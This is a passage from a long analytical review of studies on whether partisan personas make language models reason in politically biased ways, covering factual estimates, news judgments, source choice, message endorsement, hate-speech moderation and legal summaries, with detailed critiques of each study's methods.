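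The study's narrow margins of error mostly reflect how much the results varied between runs. All 12 runs used the same questions and, in the biography condition, the same 35 people for each party. The margins therefore don't show whether the personas would differ in the same way on five other questions, and the dominance of a single question suggests that they might not.

### What same-party feedback did

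People's error fell by 33.16 points on average because of feedback from their own party. The largest reduction for a model was 7.59 points, for ChatGPT with biographies and no chain of thought. With chain of thought, the reduction was only 1.08 points. ChatGPT's groups had less room to improve because their first estimates were already closer to the truth than people's.

One question again accounts for the result. Chuang and colleagues asked how many US soldiers died in Iraq between the 2003 invasion and the 2011 withdrawal (the answer is 4,486). ChatGPT's error fell by 71.2 points on this question but rose by about 1.5 points on average on the other seven. People's error also fell most on this question, by 183.2 points, but it still fell by an average of nearly 12 points on the other seven. Real partisans did not differ reliably on the soldiers question, so the model's largest improvement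 is weak evidence of how partisan personas respond to their own side.

Chuang and colleagues also checked whether the groups improved in the same way human groups do. For each question, they measured whether agents with larger initial errors revised their answers more, controlling for how far each agent's answer was from the average it saw. The groups became more accurate only on questions where agents with larger errors did revise more. On military spending, the correlation between initial error and revision was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the error rose by 11.5 points. This pattern resembles the human mechanism, but it also follows almost directly from how averages work, since an average moves towards the truth mainly when the members furthest from the truth move most.

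In the human experiment, some groups answered three times without any feedback, so Becker and colleagues could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of answering again. Chuang and colleagues describe no such groups for the models, so some of the change between rounds may have come from repeating the question.

Copies of one model may also be too alike to correct each other. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), which does not study partisan personas, reports a similar problem in crowds made up only of language models. Averaging the models' answers reduced their biases but did not remove them, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety within the group. Crowds that included people did better. Same-party discussion can also make personas less accurate, as it did in an experiment with news that the next section covers.

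### Training a model on partisans' answers

Chuang and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on answers from the human experiment, making one model from Republicans' answers and another from Democrats'. The training examples contained no personas and covered four of the questions, on military spending, immigration, the change in unemployment and soldiers killed in Iraq. The researchers held out the other four questions to test whether anything the models learned would carry over.

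| | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan bias, training questions | −26.68 | 28.53 | 43.80 |
| Partisan bias, held-out questions | 2.20 | 17.87 | 17.67 |
| Change in error, training questions | 7.27 | −21.59 | −54.15 |
| Change in error, held-out questions | 2.31 | −14.10 | −12.16 |

On the training questions, the bias changed direction and came much closer to the human figure, as we would expect of a model trained on those answers. The held-out results almost match people's, but they are fragile. Only two of the held-out questions, on the unemployment rate and on taxes, count towards the bias. The first closely resembles a training question about how much unemployment changed under Obama, to which many people had correctly given a negative number. The fine-tuned models seem to have confused the two, since up to 85 per cent of their estimates of the unemployment rate were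 negative, which is impossible.

Before calculating the results, Chuang and colleagues excluded impossible or wildly unrealistic answers, which removed 30 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers to held-out questions, compared with about 9 per cent of people's. The values they print for the two held-out questions are 91.4 for the unemployment rate and −6.6 for taxes. These average about 42, which does not match the 17.87 in their table. On taxes, the bias was 12.1 before training, in the same direction as people's, and training reversed its direction.

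Chuang and colleagues' summary score, the Human Likeness Index, has a related weakness. It adds partisan bias to the reduction in error and has no upper limit, so a model far more partisan than any real group would count as more human than people. People score 66.5 on the index and the best ChatGPT condition scores 12.82, but on the held-out questions the fine-tuned models scored 31.97 and people scored 29.83.

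### What slanted estimates can show

These results are evidence that a persona prompt can change a model's factual estimates, and that the size and even the direction of the change depend on how the researcher writes the persona. A result from a one-line prompt may not hold when the prompt is a biography of someone in the same party. The results are weak evidence that the personas make errors like those of real partisans, because most of the resemblance depends on one question and the prompt contained some of the partisan beliefs.

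These results cannot show that a persona weighs evidence unevenly, since the agents had no evidence about unemployment or immigration to weigh. An agent that gives a higher unemployment figure as a Republican may have shifted its starting belief, or it may be giving the answer it associates with Republicans. The only new information came from other agents in the same party. To test for uneven weighing, a researcher could show agents the same average and say in half of the cases that it came from the other party. Even then, an agent might move further toward its own party's average because it trusted that party's knowledge more, without any directional goal, which is the Bayesian objection again.

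The main comparison also has no condition without a persona, so we cannot calculate the persona cost or tell whether the model can reliably answer correctly without one. Suppose a model without a persona always answers 4.9 per cent to the unemployment question, which is correct, but answers 7 per cent as a Republican. The persona has then led it away from the correct answer. If its answers without a persona instead range from 4 to 10 per cent, it cannot reliably give the figure, and the persona may only be influencing a guess. Both cases would produce the same partisan bias, but the first would be more worrying for someone who relies on the model for facts.

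This matters more for current models, which can probably recall more of these figures than gpt-3.5-turbo could. They may give the right answer whatever the persona, or they may deliberately give a wrong one to fit it. The 2023 results do not show which. Later research on partisan personas does not always help, because some of it uses questions whose answers cannot be marked right or wrong. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), for example, asks personas how open-minded or intelligent Democrats and Republicans are compared with other Americans, and researchers can only compare the replies with those of real partisans. Repeating the factual test would also require new questions, since Becker and colleagues published theirs in 2019.

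## Do partisan personas judge news and choose sources by party?

A news claim usually has a speaker and often makes one party look good, so it gives a persona more to react to than a question about the unemployment rate does. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) gave political claims to groups of Democratic or Republican personas and counted how many the groups judged correctly. In another experiment, they let personas choose whom to consult about a puzzle unrelated to politics. They ran both experiments on GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, all much less capable than today's models.

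### Judging claims in a one-party group

Each group consisted of four copies of one model. In the main condition, a one-line persona told all four to assume they were Democrats, or all four that they were Republicans. Each group discussed a claim in four rounds:

1. Each agent said whether the claim was true or misinformation, without seeing the others' answers.
2. The agents saw everyone's answers and tried to convince each other.
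3. The prompt told the agents to be open to the others' views.
4. Each agent gave a final answer on its own, with the discussion in its memory.

In the first and last rounds, the prompt told agents to decide based on their background as a Democrat or Republican, which comes close to asking them to imitate one.

Borah and colleagues took 5,000 claims from each of two collections, half of them true and half false. LIAR contains short statements rated by fact-checkers, such as Donald Trump's remark that gross domestic product is never below zero (growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years). The researchers counted ratings of "half true" or better as true and "barely true" or worse as false, so some items were close to the dividing line. The prompt also named the speaker of each LIAR statement. The other collection, Fake News Elections, contains much longer extracts from 2023 news coverage,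 labelled real or fake.

The table shows the percentage of claims that one-party groups judged correctly after discussion.

| | LIAR, Democrats | LIAR, Republicans | Election news, Democrats | Election news, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.8 | 33.7 | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 37.2 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 41.9 |

Borah and colleagues report that all three models were less accurate after the discussion than before it, on both collections. They compare the decline to an echo chamber, in which people hear only views like their own. Real partisans became more accurate when they saw their own party's average estimates, but unlike these agents, they did not have to argue for their answers.

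The researchers tested groups of two Democrats and two Republicans as a remedy. These mixed groups ended up more accurate than either kind of one-party group for every model and collection, which suggests that sharing a party contributed to the decline in accuracy. But the experiment had no groups without personas, so we can't tell how much accuracy the agents would have lost from arguing alone.

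### Why a lower score for Republicans is not a congruence gap

Borah and colleagues write that Republican personas were less accurate, and suggest that models may associate stronger biases with them. Their table clearly shows lower accuracy for only one of the three models, Llama, whose Republican groups scored 5 points lower than its Democratic groups on LIAR and 8 points lower on election news. Qwen's Republican groups scored at most 1 point lower, and GPT-3.5's scored 2 to 3 points higher. The paper names Qwen as the exception, but in the table the exception is GPT-3.5.

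Even Llama's result doesn't show that its Republican personas were more partisan. To calculate a congruence gap, a researcher has to sort the claims by which party the correct answer suits. Borah and colleagues chose equal numbers of LIAR claims from Democratic and Republican speakers, and half of all the claims were true. But they don't say whether half of each party's claims were true, and they don't report accuracy for each party's claims separately.

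An invented set of 1,000 claims shows why this matters. It meets both of the conditions that Borah and colleagues describe:

| | Claims by Democrats | Claims by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| True | 300 | 200 |
| False | 200 | 300 |

Suppose each persona accepts everything its own party says and rejects everything the other party says. The Democratic persona correctly accepts 300 true claims and correctly rejects 300 false ones, so it scores 60 per cent. The Republican persona gets 200 of each right and scores 40 per cent. Both have a congruence gap of 100 points, because each is right exactly when the correct answer suits its party. The 20-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from the choice of claims.

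The example also shows that party loyalty can't fully explain Llama's and Qwen's low scores. A persona that guessed would score about 50 per cent. If one persona accepted exactly the claims that the other rejected, their scores would add up to 100 per cent, as they do in the example. Llama's two LIAR scores add up to only 72.5 per cent, so both personas were wrong about the same claim much more often than both were right.

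Borah and colleagues do not explain these scores. Some replies may have fit neither permitted answer and been counted as errors. Whatever the cause, it lowered accuracy for both parties, possibly more for one than the other.

LIAR records each speaker's party, so researchers could sort the existing results by party. This measure would be imperfect, since politicians sometimes criticise their own side. For the election news, someone would first have to judge which party each extract favoured. Researchers could also change the speaker's name while keeping the claim the same, but the Bayesian objection would apply to any difference in the answers.

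### Choosing whom to consult

The experiment on choosing sources mostly avoids the problem of sorting claims, because the best source is the same whatever the persona's politics. Borah and colleagues adapted it from an experiment on people in *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), using 50 agents with varying political preferences.

In the learning stage, an agent sees sentences such as "Two birds fly in the garden" and learns whether each one fits a pattern called Merlin. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so there is no real pattern to find. In between, the agent sees political statements such as "Labour unions hurt the economy". It also sees how four sources respond to the two kinds of item:

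| Source | Agrees with the agent on politics | Correct about the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 80% | 80% |
| Like-minded and guessing | 80% | 50% |
| Opposed and accurate | 20% | 80% |
| Opposed and guessing | 20% | 50% |

In the choice stage, the agent answers a new pattern question and rates its confidence. It then chooses one of two sources to consult and sees that source's answer. It can revise its own answer before rating its confidence again.

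The most informative trials offer a choice between the like-minded source that guesses and the opposed source that is accurate. To answer correctly, an agent that has learned how accurate the sources are should choose the opposed one. GPT-3.5 chose the like-minded source in 71.8 per cent of these trials, Qwen in 82.8 per cent and Llama in 88.6 per cent.

The personas strongly preferred to consult sources from their own side, but there is much less evidence that those sources raised their confidence more than opposed ones did. GPT-3.5's confidence rose in 25.9 per cent of cases after it consulted a like-minded source and in 23.3 per cent after it consulted an opposed one. The corresponding figures were 30.3 and 24.7 per cent for Llama, and 9 and 5 per cent for Qwen.

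### How people chose

Marks and colleagues used coloured shapes instead of sentences. People had to learn which shapes were "blaps", a category that was also random, and they expected to earn more for better performance. They rated each source's competence at the task, then made 120 choices between pairs of sources. The first version of the experiment was completed by 97 people and the second by 101.

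| Source | Share of choices, first | Share of choices, second | Competence rating, first | Competence rating, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed and accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Each source was available in half of the trials, so someone with no preference would choose each one 25 per cent of the time. People favoured accurate sources and like-minded sources. They chose the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate but opposed source, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

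In both experiments, people rated the like-minded source that guessed as more competent at the task than the opposed source that was accurate. Marks and colleagues' analysis suggests that this mistake accounts for part of the preference for like-minded sources. They attribute the mistake to a halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one respect spreads to others. People may therefore have been looking for the best adviser and misjudged who it was, without any wish to protect their group.

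Politics mattered less once people had heard the advice. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with the source they had chosen changed their answer 57 per cent of the time if the source shared their politics but was guessing, and 58 per cent of the time if it had opposing politics but was accurate. In the second experiment, the figures were 45 and 52 per cent.

The way Marks and colleagues selected participants may have exaggerated the role of politics. To reach the choice stage, people had to correctly identify, in at least 11 of 12 comparisons, which of two sources was more similar to them. More than a third failed in each experiment. The test removed inattentive people, but it may also have removed people who ignored the political statements to concentrate on the shapes. The experiments included no equivalent test of whether people had noticed which sources were accurate.

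Another human study, *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, found that agreeing with an expert about abortion affected people's trust in the expert more than twice as much as whether the expert had a relevant academic background. People's prior beliefs about abortion could explain some of this, since those beliefs give them a reason to doubt an expert who disagrees, whereas disagreeing with someone about labour unions gives little reason to doubt their judgment of shapes.

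### Why the models' preference may look so strong

The models' preference for like-minded sources appears stronger than people's. People chose the like-minded source that guessed in about 60 per cent of the trials that offered it in the first human experiment, and in about 54 per cent in the second. The human figures include trials that paired this source with each of the three others, so they are not directly comparable with the models' 72 to 89 per cent.

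Borah and colleagues also found a strong preference for agreement when they simulated an experiment that Rokeach and Mezei published in 1966. In the original, a participant discussed a topic with four people, two of the participant's own race and two of another. One person in each pair agreed with the participant and the other disagreed. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee with or, in another setting, to work with. People picked the two who agreed with them 20 to 40 per cent of the time for coffee and 58 to 62 per cent of the time for work. On average, GPT-3.5 picked those two 93 per cent of the time, Qwen 67 per cent and Llama 66 per cent. Random choice would pick them about 17 per cent of the time.

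The agents had little more than a name, a group and a few sentences of opinion for each companion, while the human participants had met theirs in person. A model may therefore choose companions who agree with it even if it has no strong tendency to favour its own side. The same could be true of the pattern task, where the agents had only the sources' answers to go on.

The agents may also have had too little evidence to tell which sources were accurate. Marks and colleagues' participants saw 20 answers about shapes from each source, while Borah and colleagues gave each agent 20 learning trials in total. If those trials were split evenly among the four sources and the two kinds of item, the agent saw only two or three pattern answers from each source. After three answers each, there is about a 35 per cent chance that a source that guesses has done at least as well as one that is 80 per cent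 accurate. After 20 answers each, the chance is only about 3 per cent.

Political agreement is easier to learn from a few examples than accuracy, because the sources differed by 60 percentage points in agreement and only 30 in accuracy. After three political answers from each source, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that an opposed source has agreed with the agent at least as often as a like-minded one. An agent that slightly expected like-minded sources to be more reliable could therefore reasonably keep choosing them. The Bayesian objection applies here too, and more strongly to the models than to the people, who had much more evidence against that expectation.

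Researchers could address this by giving agents more learning trials and asking them to rate each source's accuracy before they choose. If an agent correctly rated the opposed source as more accurate and still chose the like-minded one, lack of evidence would not explain the choice. Researchers could also replace the political statements with questions about music, as Marks and colleagues suggest doing with people. An equally strong preference for like-minded sources would then mean that the model favours agreement in general, not just political agreement.

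### Sharing a story and believing it

Party loyalty can lead people to share stories they doubt or hold back stories they believe. In *I'll believe it when I see it*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) studied sharing in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL on political news from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The first version of the study used 200 items and a later one used 500, each split equally between true and false.

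The prompt describes a social media user, such as a young Black man who identifies as a Democrat, and asks how likely that user would be to share a post. The model reasons step by step, then rates the likelihood from 1 to 5. Plebe and colleagues chose this wording because models often refused to engage with controversial stories when told to adopt a persona. The model is therefore predicting someone else's behaviour, and its ratings don't show whether it would judge the story true.

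One of their examples shows how much this can matter, although it involves personality instead of party. The story was a false claim about election bribery in Wisconsin. When the prompt told Claude 3 Haiku to adopt psychopathic traits, it declined to share the story in every run. When the prompt asked what a user with those traits would do, it predicted in every run that the user would share it.

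In the 200-item version, sharing correlated more strongly with a story's truth (0.42) than with the user's party (0.12). The party correlation ranged from 0.05 in LLaVA to 0.24 in Claude 3 Haiku. It measures only whether users from one party share more than users from the other, so it would be zero if Democrats and Republicans shared equally often but chose entirely different stories.

The models predicted that Democratic users would share true stories more often than false ones, and that this difference would be smaller for Republican users. They predicted that some groups of white Republicans would share false stories at least as often as true ones. Plebe and colleagues describe this as reduced sensitivity to truth.

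However, Plebe and colleagues did not sort the stories by which party each one favoured, so the difficulty with the LIAR results applies here too. Recent stories in the collection are mostly about the Trump administration, and the false ones include Trump's claim that a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally did not exist. If more of the false stories favoured Republicans and more of the true ones favoured Democrats, users who shared only what suited their party would produce this pattern even if both sides were equally partisan. The researchers acknowledge that the partisan content of the news may partly explain the effect of party.

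One of the published responses shows a model using party in its reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku had to predict whether an older white Republican woman would share a true claim by a Democratic official that Black-owned small businesses had grown quickly under Joe Biden. It reasoned that she might doubt good economic news credited to a Democratic administration, and that the growth of Black-owned businesses might not matter much to her. It gave a rating of 2, meaning she would probably not share the claim.

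The first reason is about whether the user would believe the claim and the second is about whether she would care about it, but the rating combines the two. A researcher could separate them by asking in one conversation whether she would think the claim was true, and in another whether she would share it.

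## Do personas rate messages and arguments by which side they serve?

Researchers have also asked models for narrower judgments than whether someone will share a story, such as how strongly a persona supports a message, whether a post is hateful, and what to include in a summary of a court decision. A persona that favours its own side should rate messages that help that side higher and recognise abuse aimed at that side more readily.

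### Endorsing tweets and news passages

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six models how likely they were to endorse political messages. All six are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They have about 4 to 9 billion weights each, far fewer than today's leading models. The prompt told the model that it was a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user, then asked for a rating from 1 (extremely unlikely to endorse) to 5 (extremely likely). The software blocked any other output, so the models could neither refuse nor write out their reasoning.

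The messages were 7,730 tweets, mostly about the war in Ukraine, and 3,532 passages from news articles. In each collection, half the messages used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language (emotionally charged wording) or appeals to fear and prejudice. The original annotators found no persuasion technique in the other half.

Antelmi and colleagues summarised the ratings with a regression, an equation that predicts a rating from features of the message and the persona:

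rating = b0 + bT·T + bL·L + bR·R + bTL·T·L + bTR·T·R + model adjustment

T is 1 if the message uses a technique and 0 if it does not. L is 1 for the left-leaning persona, R is 1 for the right-leaning persona, and both are 0 for the typical user. The model adjustment allows for models that give higher or lower ratings throughout. The regression produced these values:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Tweets | News |
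|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Typical user, no technique | 2.916 | 3.179 |
| bT | Effect of a technique on the typical user | −0.813 | −0.127 |
| bL | Effect of the left persona, no technique | 0.439 | −0.029 |
| bR | Effect of the right persona, no technique | 0.518 | 0.210 |
| bTL | Extra effect of a technique on the left persona | −0.130 | 0.013 |
| bTR | Extra effect of a technique on the right persona | 0.810 | 0.288 |

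To predict how a right-leaning persona rates a tweet that uses a technique, we add the terms that apply: 2.916 − 0.813 + 0.518 + 0.810 = 3.431. For a left-leaning persona, the sum is 2.916 − 0.813 + 0.439 − 0.130 = 2.412. The same method gives all the predicted ratings:

| | Typical user | Left persona | Right persona | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without a technique | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
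| Tweets with a technique | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.02 |
| News without a technique | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.24 |
| News with a technique | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.51 |

The left and right personas gave almost the same ratings to tweets without a technique, but their ratings of tweets with one differed by about one point on a five-point scale. The gap is large because the right persona rated these tweets 1.33 points higher than the typical user did, while the left persona rated them only 0.31 points higher. The gap also grew when news passages used a technique, but by much less.

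The effect varied by technique. Ratings here are compared with the typical user's rating of messages that used no technique. The typical user and the left persona lowered their ratings of tweets most for name-calling and slogans. The right persona raised its ratings most for appeals to fear and loaded language in tweets, and for slogans in news.

### Why the right-leaning persona may have given higher ratings

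Endorsing a message is different from judging it true or well argued. Someone can endorse a slogan that makes no factual claim, or decline to endorse an accurate statement because it is rude. The ratings therefore cannot show that propaganda deceived the right-wing persona. They also have no correct answers, so they cannot be used to calculate a congruence gap.

The political slant of the messages could produce much of the pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that both personas ignore persuasion techniques and give a 4 to any message that suits their side and a 2 to any that suits the other. If three quarters of the messages with a technique suit the right, the right persona will give them an average of 3.5 and the left persona 2.5. If messages without a technique are evenly divided, both personas will give them an average of 3. The gap between the personas then grows from zero to one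 point when messages use a technique, much as it did for the tweets.

The tweets may well have been unbalanced in this way. They come from a collection introduced in *HQP* (2023), whose creators set out to gather Russian propaganda about the 2022 invasion. Antelmi and colleagues used software to sort the tweets into 17 topics, including "Ukrainian Nazis", "Azov Nazis", "NATO Threat" and "Donbass Genocide". These four topics contain 27 per cent of the tweets the software could sort. A model that associates right-leaning users with hostility to Ukraine or NATO might endorse such tweets because of what they claim, whether or not they use loaded language.

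The results by topic are mixed. In the news passages, the right-wing persona's ratings rose most on topics such as border security, immigration arrests and Facebook censorship, while the differences were smaller or less consistent on London protests and a disease outbreak. This suggests that the ratings depend heavily on subject matter. In the tweets, however, the gap between the personas was fairly stable across topics, including ones whose labels suggest criticism of Russia. That is harder to explain by slant alone, but a topic label does not determine which side a tweet takes, since a tweet under "Putin Hitler" could make the comparison or object to it.

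Alternatively, the models may associate inflammatory language with right-leaning users, whatever its target. Researchers could distinguish this from an effect of slant by writing a plain and an inflammatory version of one message from each side. If only slant matters, the right-leaning persona should prefer the right-wing message in both versions. If the models associate inflammatory language with the right, it should raise that persona's ratings even when the message attacks the right.

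The size of the gap also depends on details of the method. Antelmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked how much the user would support the message, on a scale that ran in the opposite direction. After they reversed the scores to match, the two ratings of the same tweet differed by an average of 1.05 points, about as much as the left and right personas' ratings had differed. Such differences can cancel out over thousands of tweets, and the researchers report that the main patterns were broadly the same. The separation was clearest in Llama, Qwen and Aya, but the regression assumes that a persona has the same effect on every model.

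### Recognising abuse of one's own side

Content moderation offers a better test because researchers can sort posts by their target. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. Each model took the Political Compass Test, a 62-item political questionnaire, in the role of each person. They then chose 400 personas for each model from those with the most extreme answers. The model's answers in that role, rather than an assigned party, therefore determine whether a persona counts as left- or right-wing.

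The personas first judged whether 10,000 statements were hateful, some of which were hate speech against groups such as Muslims, women or Black people. The average accuracy of the three text models was 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher with personas than without. But the personas differed in how readily they called something hateful. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 36.7 per cent of statements as hateful when given a left-wing libertarian persona and 31.5 per cent when given a right-wing authoritarian one.

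The personas then judged 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled as abusive. The table shows the percentage that the personas recognised as hate speech. Each figure is a simple average over the target groups, four on the left (liberals, communists, Democrats and left-wingers) and three on the right (right-wingers, Republicans and conservatives).

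| Persona and target | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left persona, left-wing target | 61.7 | 50.8 | 66.1 |
| Left persona, right-wing target | 54.7 | 44.2 | 57.5 |
| Right persona, left-wing target | 43.6 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Right persona, right-wing target | 41.7 | 50.9 | 68.5 |

With the smallest model, the left persona flagged more posts than the right persona whichever side they attacked, probably mainly because it took less abuse for the left persona to flag a post. With the two larger models, each persona recognised more abuse of its own side than the opposing persona did. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 76 per cent of posts attacking right-wingers when given a right-wing persona and 63 per cent when given a left-wing one. For posts attacking liberals, it flagged 51 per cent with the right-wing persona and 70 per cent with the left-wing one.

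Every post has a label, so we can calculate a congruence gap by counting abuse of the persona's own side as congruent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap is 9 points for the left persona and 19 for the right. The gaps partly reflect how easy the posts are to recognise. If attacks on the right are more blatant, for example, the right persona's gap will be too large and the left persona's too small by the same amount. Averaging the two gaps cancels this out and leaves about 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 for Llama-3.1-70B.

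Size is a plausible reason for the difference between the two Llama models, since they belong to the same family. But Civelli and colleagues chose the extreme personas separately for each model, so the larger model may have been given more extreme ones.

A more serious limitation is that all the political posts were abusive. A persona that flagged all criticism of conservatives, even mild criticism, would score 100 per cent on the attacks against them. The right-wing persona may have been better at recognising abuse of its own side, or it may have labelled almost any hostile remark about that side as hateful. Adding posts that criticise each group fairly would distinguish these possibilities. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a persona that differs from the annotators may be applying another standard instead of misreading the post.

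Even so, the results are better evidence of partisan judgment than the endorsement ratings are, because the favoured side changed with the persona while the posts stayed the same. They also fit an earlier result. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) tested 192 personas on seven models and found that the personas' attitudes were related to their labels for toxic text much as they are in people.

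### Judging who has the better argument

Having personas rate argument quality would be closer to the human research on motivated reasoning than measuring endorsement or moderation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes close to this. Models with human-like personas read debates about disputed factual claims and then judged the claims. They were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3 per cent when they did not, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges.

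These overall figures can't show whether the personas favored one side, because they don't separate claims that fit a persona's identity from claims that conflict with it. The personas also judged the claims rather than how strong each argument was, so they could have reached a correct verdict from prior knowledge without being persuaded by the better debater.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving personas pairs of arguments that have the same flaw but opposite conclusions. One might be "Crime fell after the city banned handguns, so the ban worked," and the other "Crime fell after the city lifted its handgun ban, so lifting it worked." Neither argument rules out other causes of the fall in crime, so a persona that accepts one and objects to the other is judging them by their conclusions. As with the handgun table, researchers should ask personas what follows from the evidence,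 not whether bans work.

To measure a persona's effect on these ratings, researchers would need the same ratings from models without a persona. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* that models without a persona accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning users, even when both groups defended the same position. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that most models' ratings of opposing arguments vary widely.

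### Summarising a court decision for a client

A model given a persona can also favour a side by what it leaves out. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. For each criminal case, the models wrote one summary as a judge, one as a prosecutor, one as a defence lawyer and one with no role. For private disputes, lawyers for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

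Other models then listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence, and checked which ones appeared in each summary. For private disputes, they used the plaintiff's point of view. They did the same for the court's legal reasoning. The main score is:

favourability = share of favourable points included − share of unfavourable points included

For example, if a summary contains 12 of the 20 facts that help the defence and 10 of the 20 that hurt it, its score is 60% − 50%, or 10 percentage points. The table shows average scores for criminal cases. Each cell has two figures because GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 each checked the summaries.

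| Role | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 and 4.8 | −4.4 and −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 and 3.0 | −7.1 and −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 and 1.9 | −9.3 and −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 and 4.1 | −2.5 and −3.6 |

The evidence for a slant in the choice of facts in criminal law is weak, although Cho and colleagues describe the patterns there as strong and consistent. The defence lawyer's summaries favoured the defence only 1 to 2 points more than the prosecutor's did, and less than summaries written with no role. The table's standard deviations range from about 1 to 8 points and often exceed the difference between roles. The contrast is clearer in the legal reasoning, where both checkers rated the defence lawyer's about 7 points more favourable to the defence than the prosecutor's. In private disputes, the checkers disagreed about which side's lawyer included more reasoning that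 helped the plaintiff.

Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. The favourability score counts only points taken from the decision, so it misses emphasis, tone and any arguments the model adds, which may account for most of the slant. The defence summaries also included fewer facts than those written with no role, although o1 made them about twice as long (670 words on average, against 337).

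The prompts probably explain much of this. The defence lawyer's prompt told the model to present the arguments that supported its client, give the facts behind them, and refute likely counterarguments, so a model that wrote a one-sided summary had followed its instructions. The prompts for the judge and the prosecutor called for impartiality or for attention to evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. Because Cho and colleagues changed the role and the instructions together, we can't tell what effect the word "lawyer" would have had alone.

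Kunda's distinction between accuracy and directional goals helps show why a professional role differs from a social identity. A defence lawyer has a directional goal, but everyone in court knows that she is there to make the best case for someone else. She can do her job without believing her client or thinking the case is strong. In Kahan's account of identity protection, by contrast, people really hold the beliefs that suit their group. The line "You are a Republican" doesn't give a model a client or an instruction to argue. If the model then misreads a table in the party's favour, the slant comes from what it associates with Republicans.

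Advocacy can still affect what people believe. Cho and colleagues cite research in which legal professionals found evidence more credible when it helped their side, and Little and Nunnari's participants became more likely to vote for a proposition after arguing for it. Researchers could check for a similar effect in models by asking the two opposing lawyer personas to estimate, in confidential advice to their clients, each side's chance of winning. If each lawyer gives its own client better odds than the opposing lawyer does, the role has changed the model's assessment of the case, not just how it presents the case.

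## Is the persona protecting an identity or imitating a stereotype?

In Kahan's account, people protect an identity because they could lose their neighbours' trust if they disagreed. A model prompted with "You are a Republican" can't lose other Republicans' trust by reading a table correctly, so if its answers still lean toward the party, something else must be the cause. The obvious candidate is imitation, either of how Republicans write or of how other people describe them.

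### A model as a role-player

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea into a general account of chat assistants. The text at the start of a conversation describes a character, and the model continues with what such a character could plausibly say. Its training text includes novels, screenplays, interviews and news articles, so it has a great many characters to draw on.

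Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, asks it a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it hadn't settled on one. In the same way, "You are a Republican" fits a rancher, a banker and a college student, and the model need not choose among them. A biography rules most of them out, which may be one reason one-line personas and biographies give such different results.

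On this account, a Republican character can appear to want the handgun ban to fail even though the model producing it has no beliefs or goals. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. They say it is unclear how well the account fits chat assistants, which are the models researchers usually use to test personas.

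One reply is that the cause makes little difference to anyone who uses the model. Shanahan and colleagues accept a version of this, pointing out that if a model can send email or use a bank account, someone it tricks into sending money will not be consoled to learn that it was only playing a role. On this functional view, researchers should ask which evidence the persona discounts and by how much, and can call the pattern identity-protective if it matches the pattern seen in humans.

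The functional view is right about the harm, but protection and imitation do not predict the same pattern everywhere. They agree about the handgun table and disagree about other cases:

| Case | Protecting an identity | Imitating a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Contested evidence, such as the handgun table | Errors favour the group's side | Errors favour the side that people associate with the group |
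| A question with no bearing on the group's beliefs, such as one about chemistry | No effect | Errors, if the group has a reputation for being bad at the subject |
| An insulting claim about the group | The persona rejects it | The persona may act it out |
| A view that outsiders wrongly attribute to the group | The persona follows the group's real view | The persona follows the attributed view |

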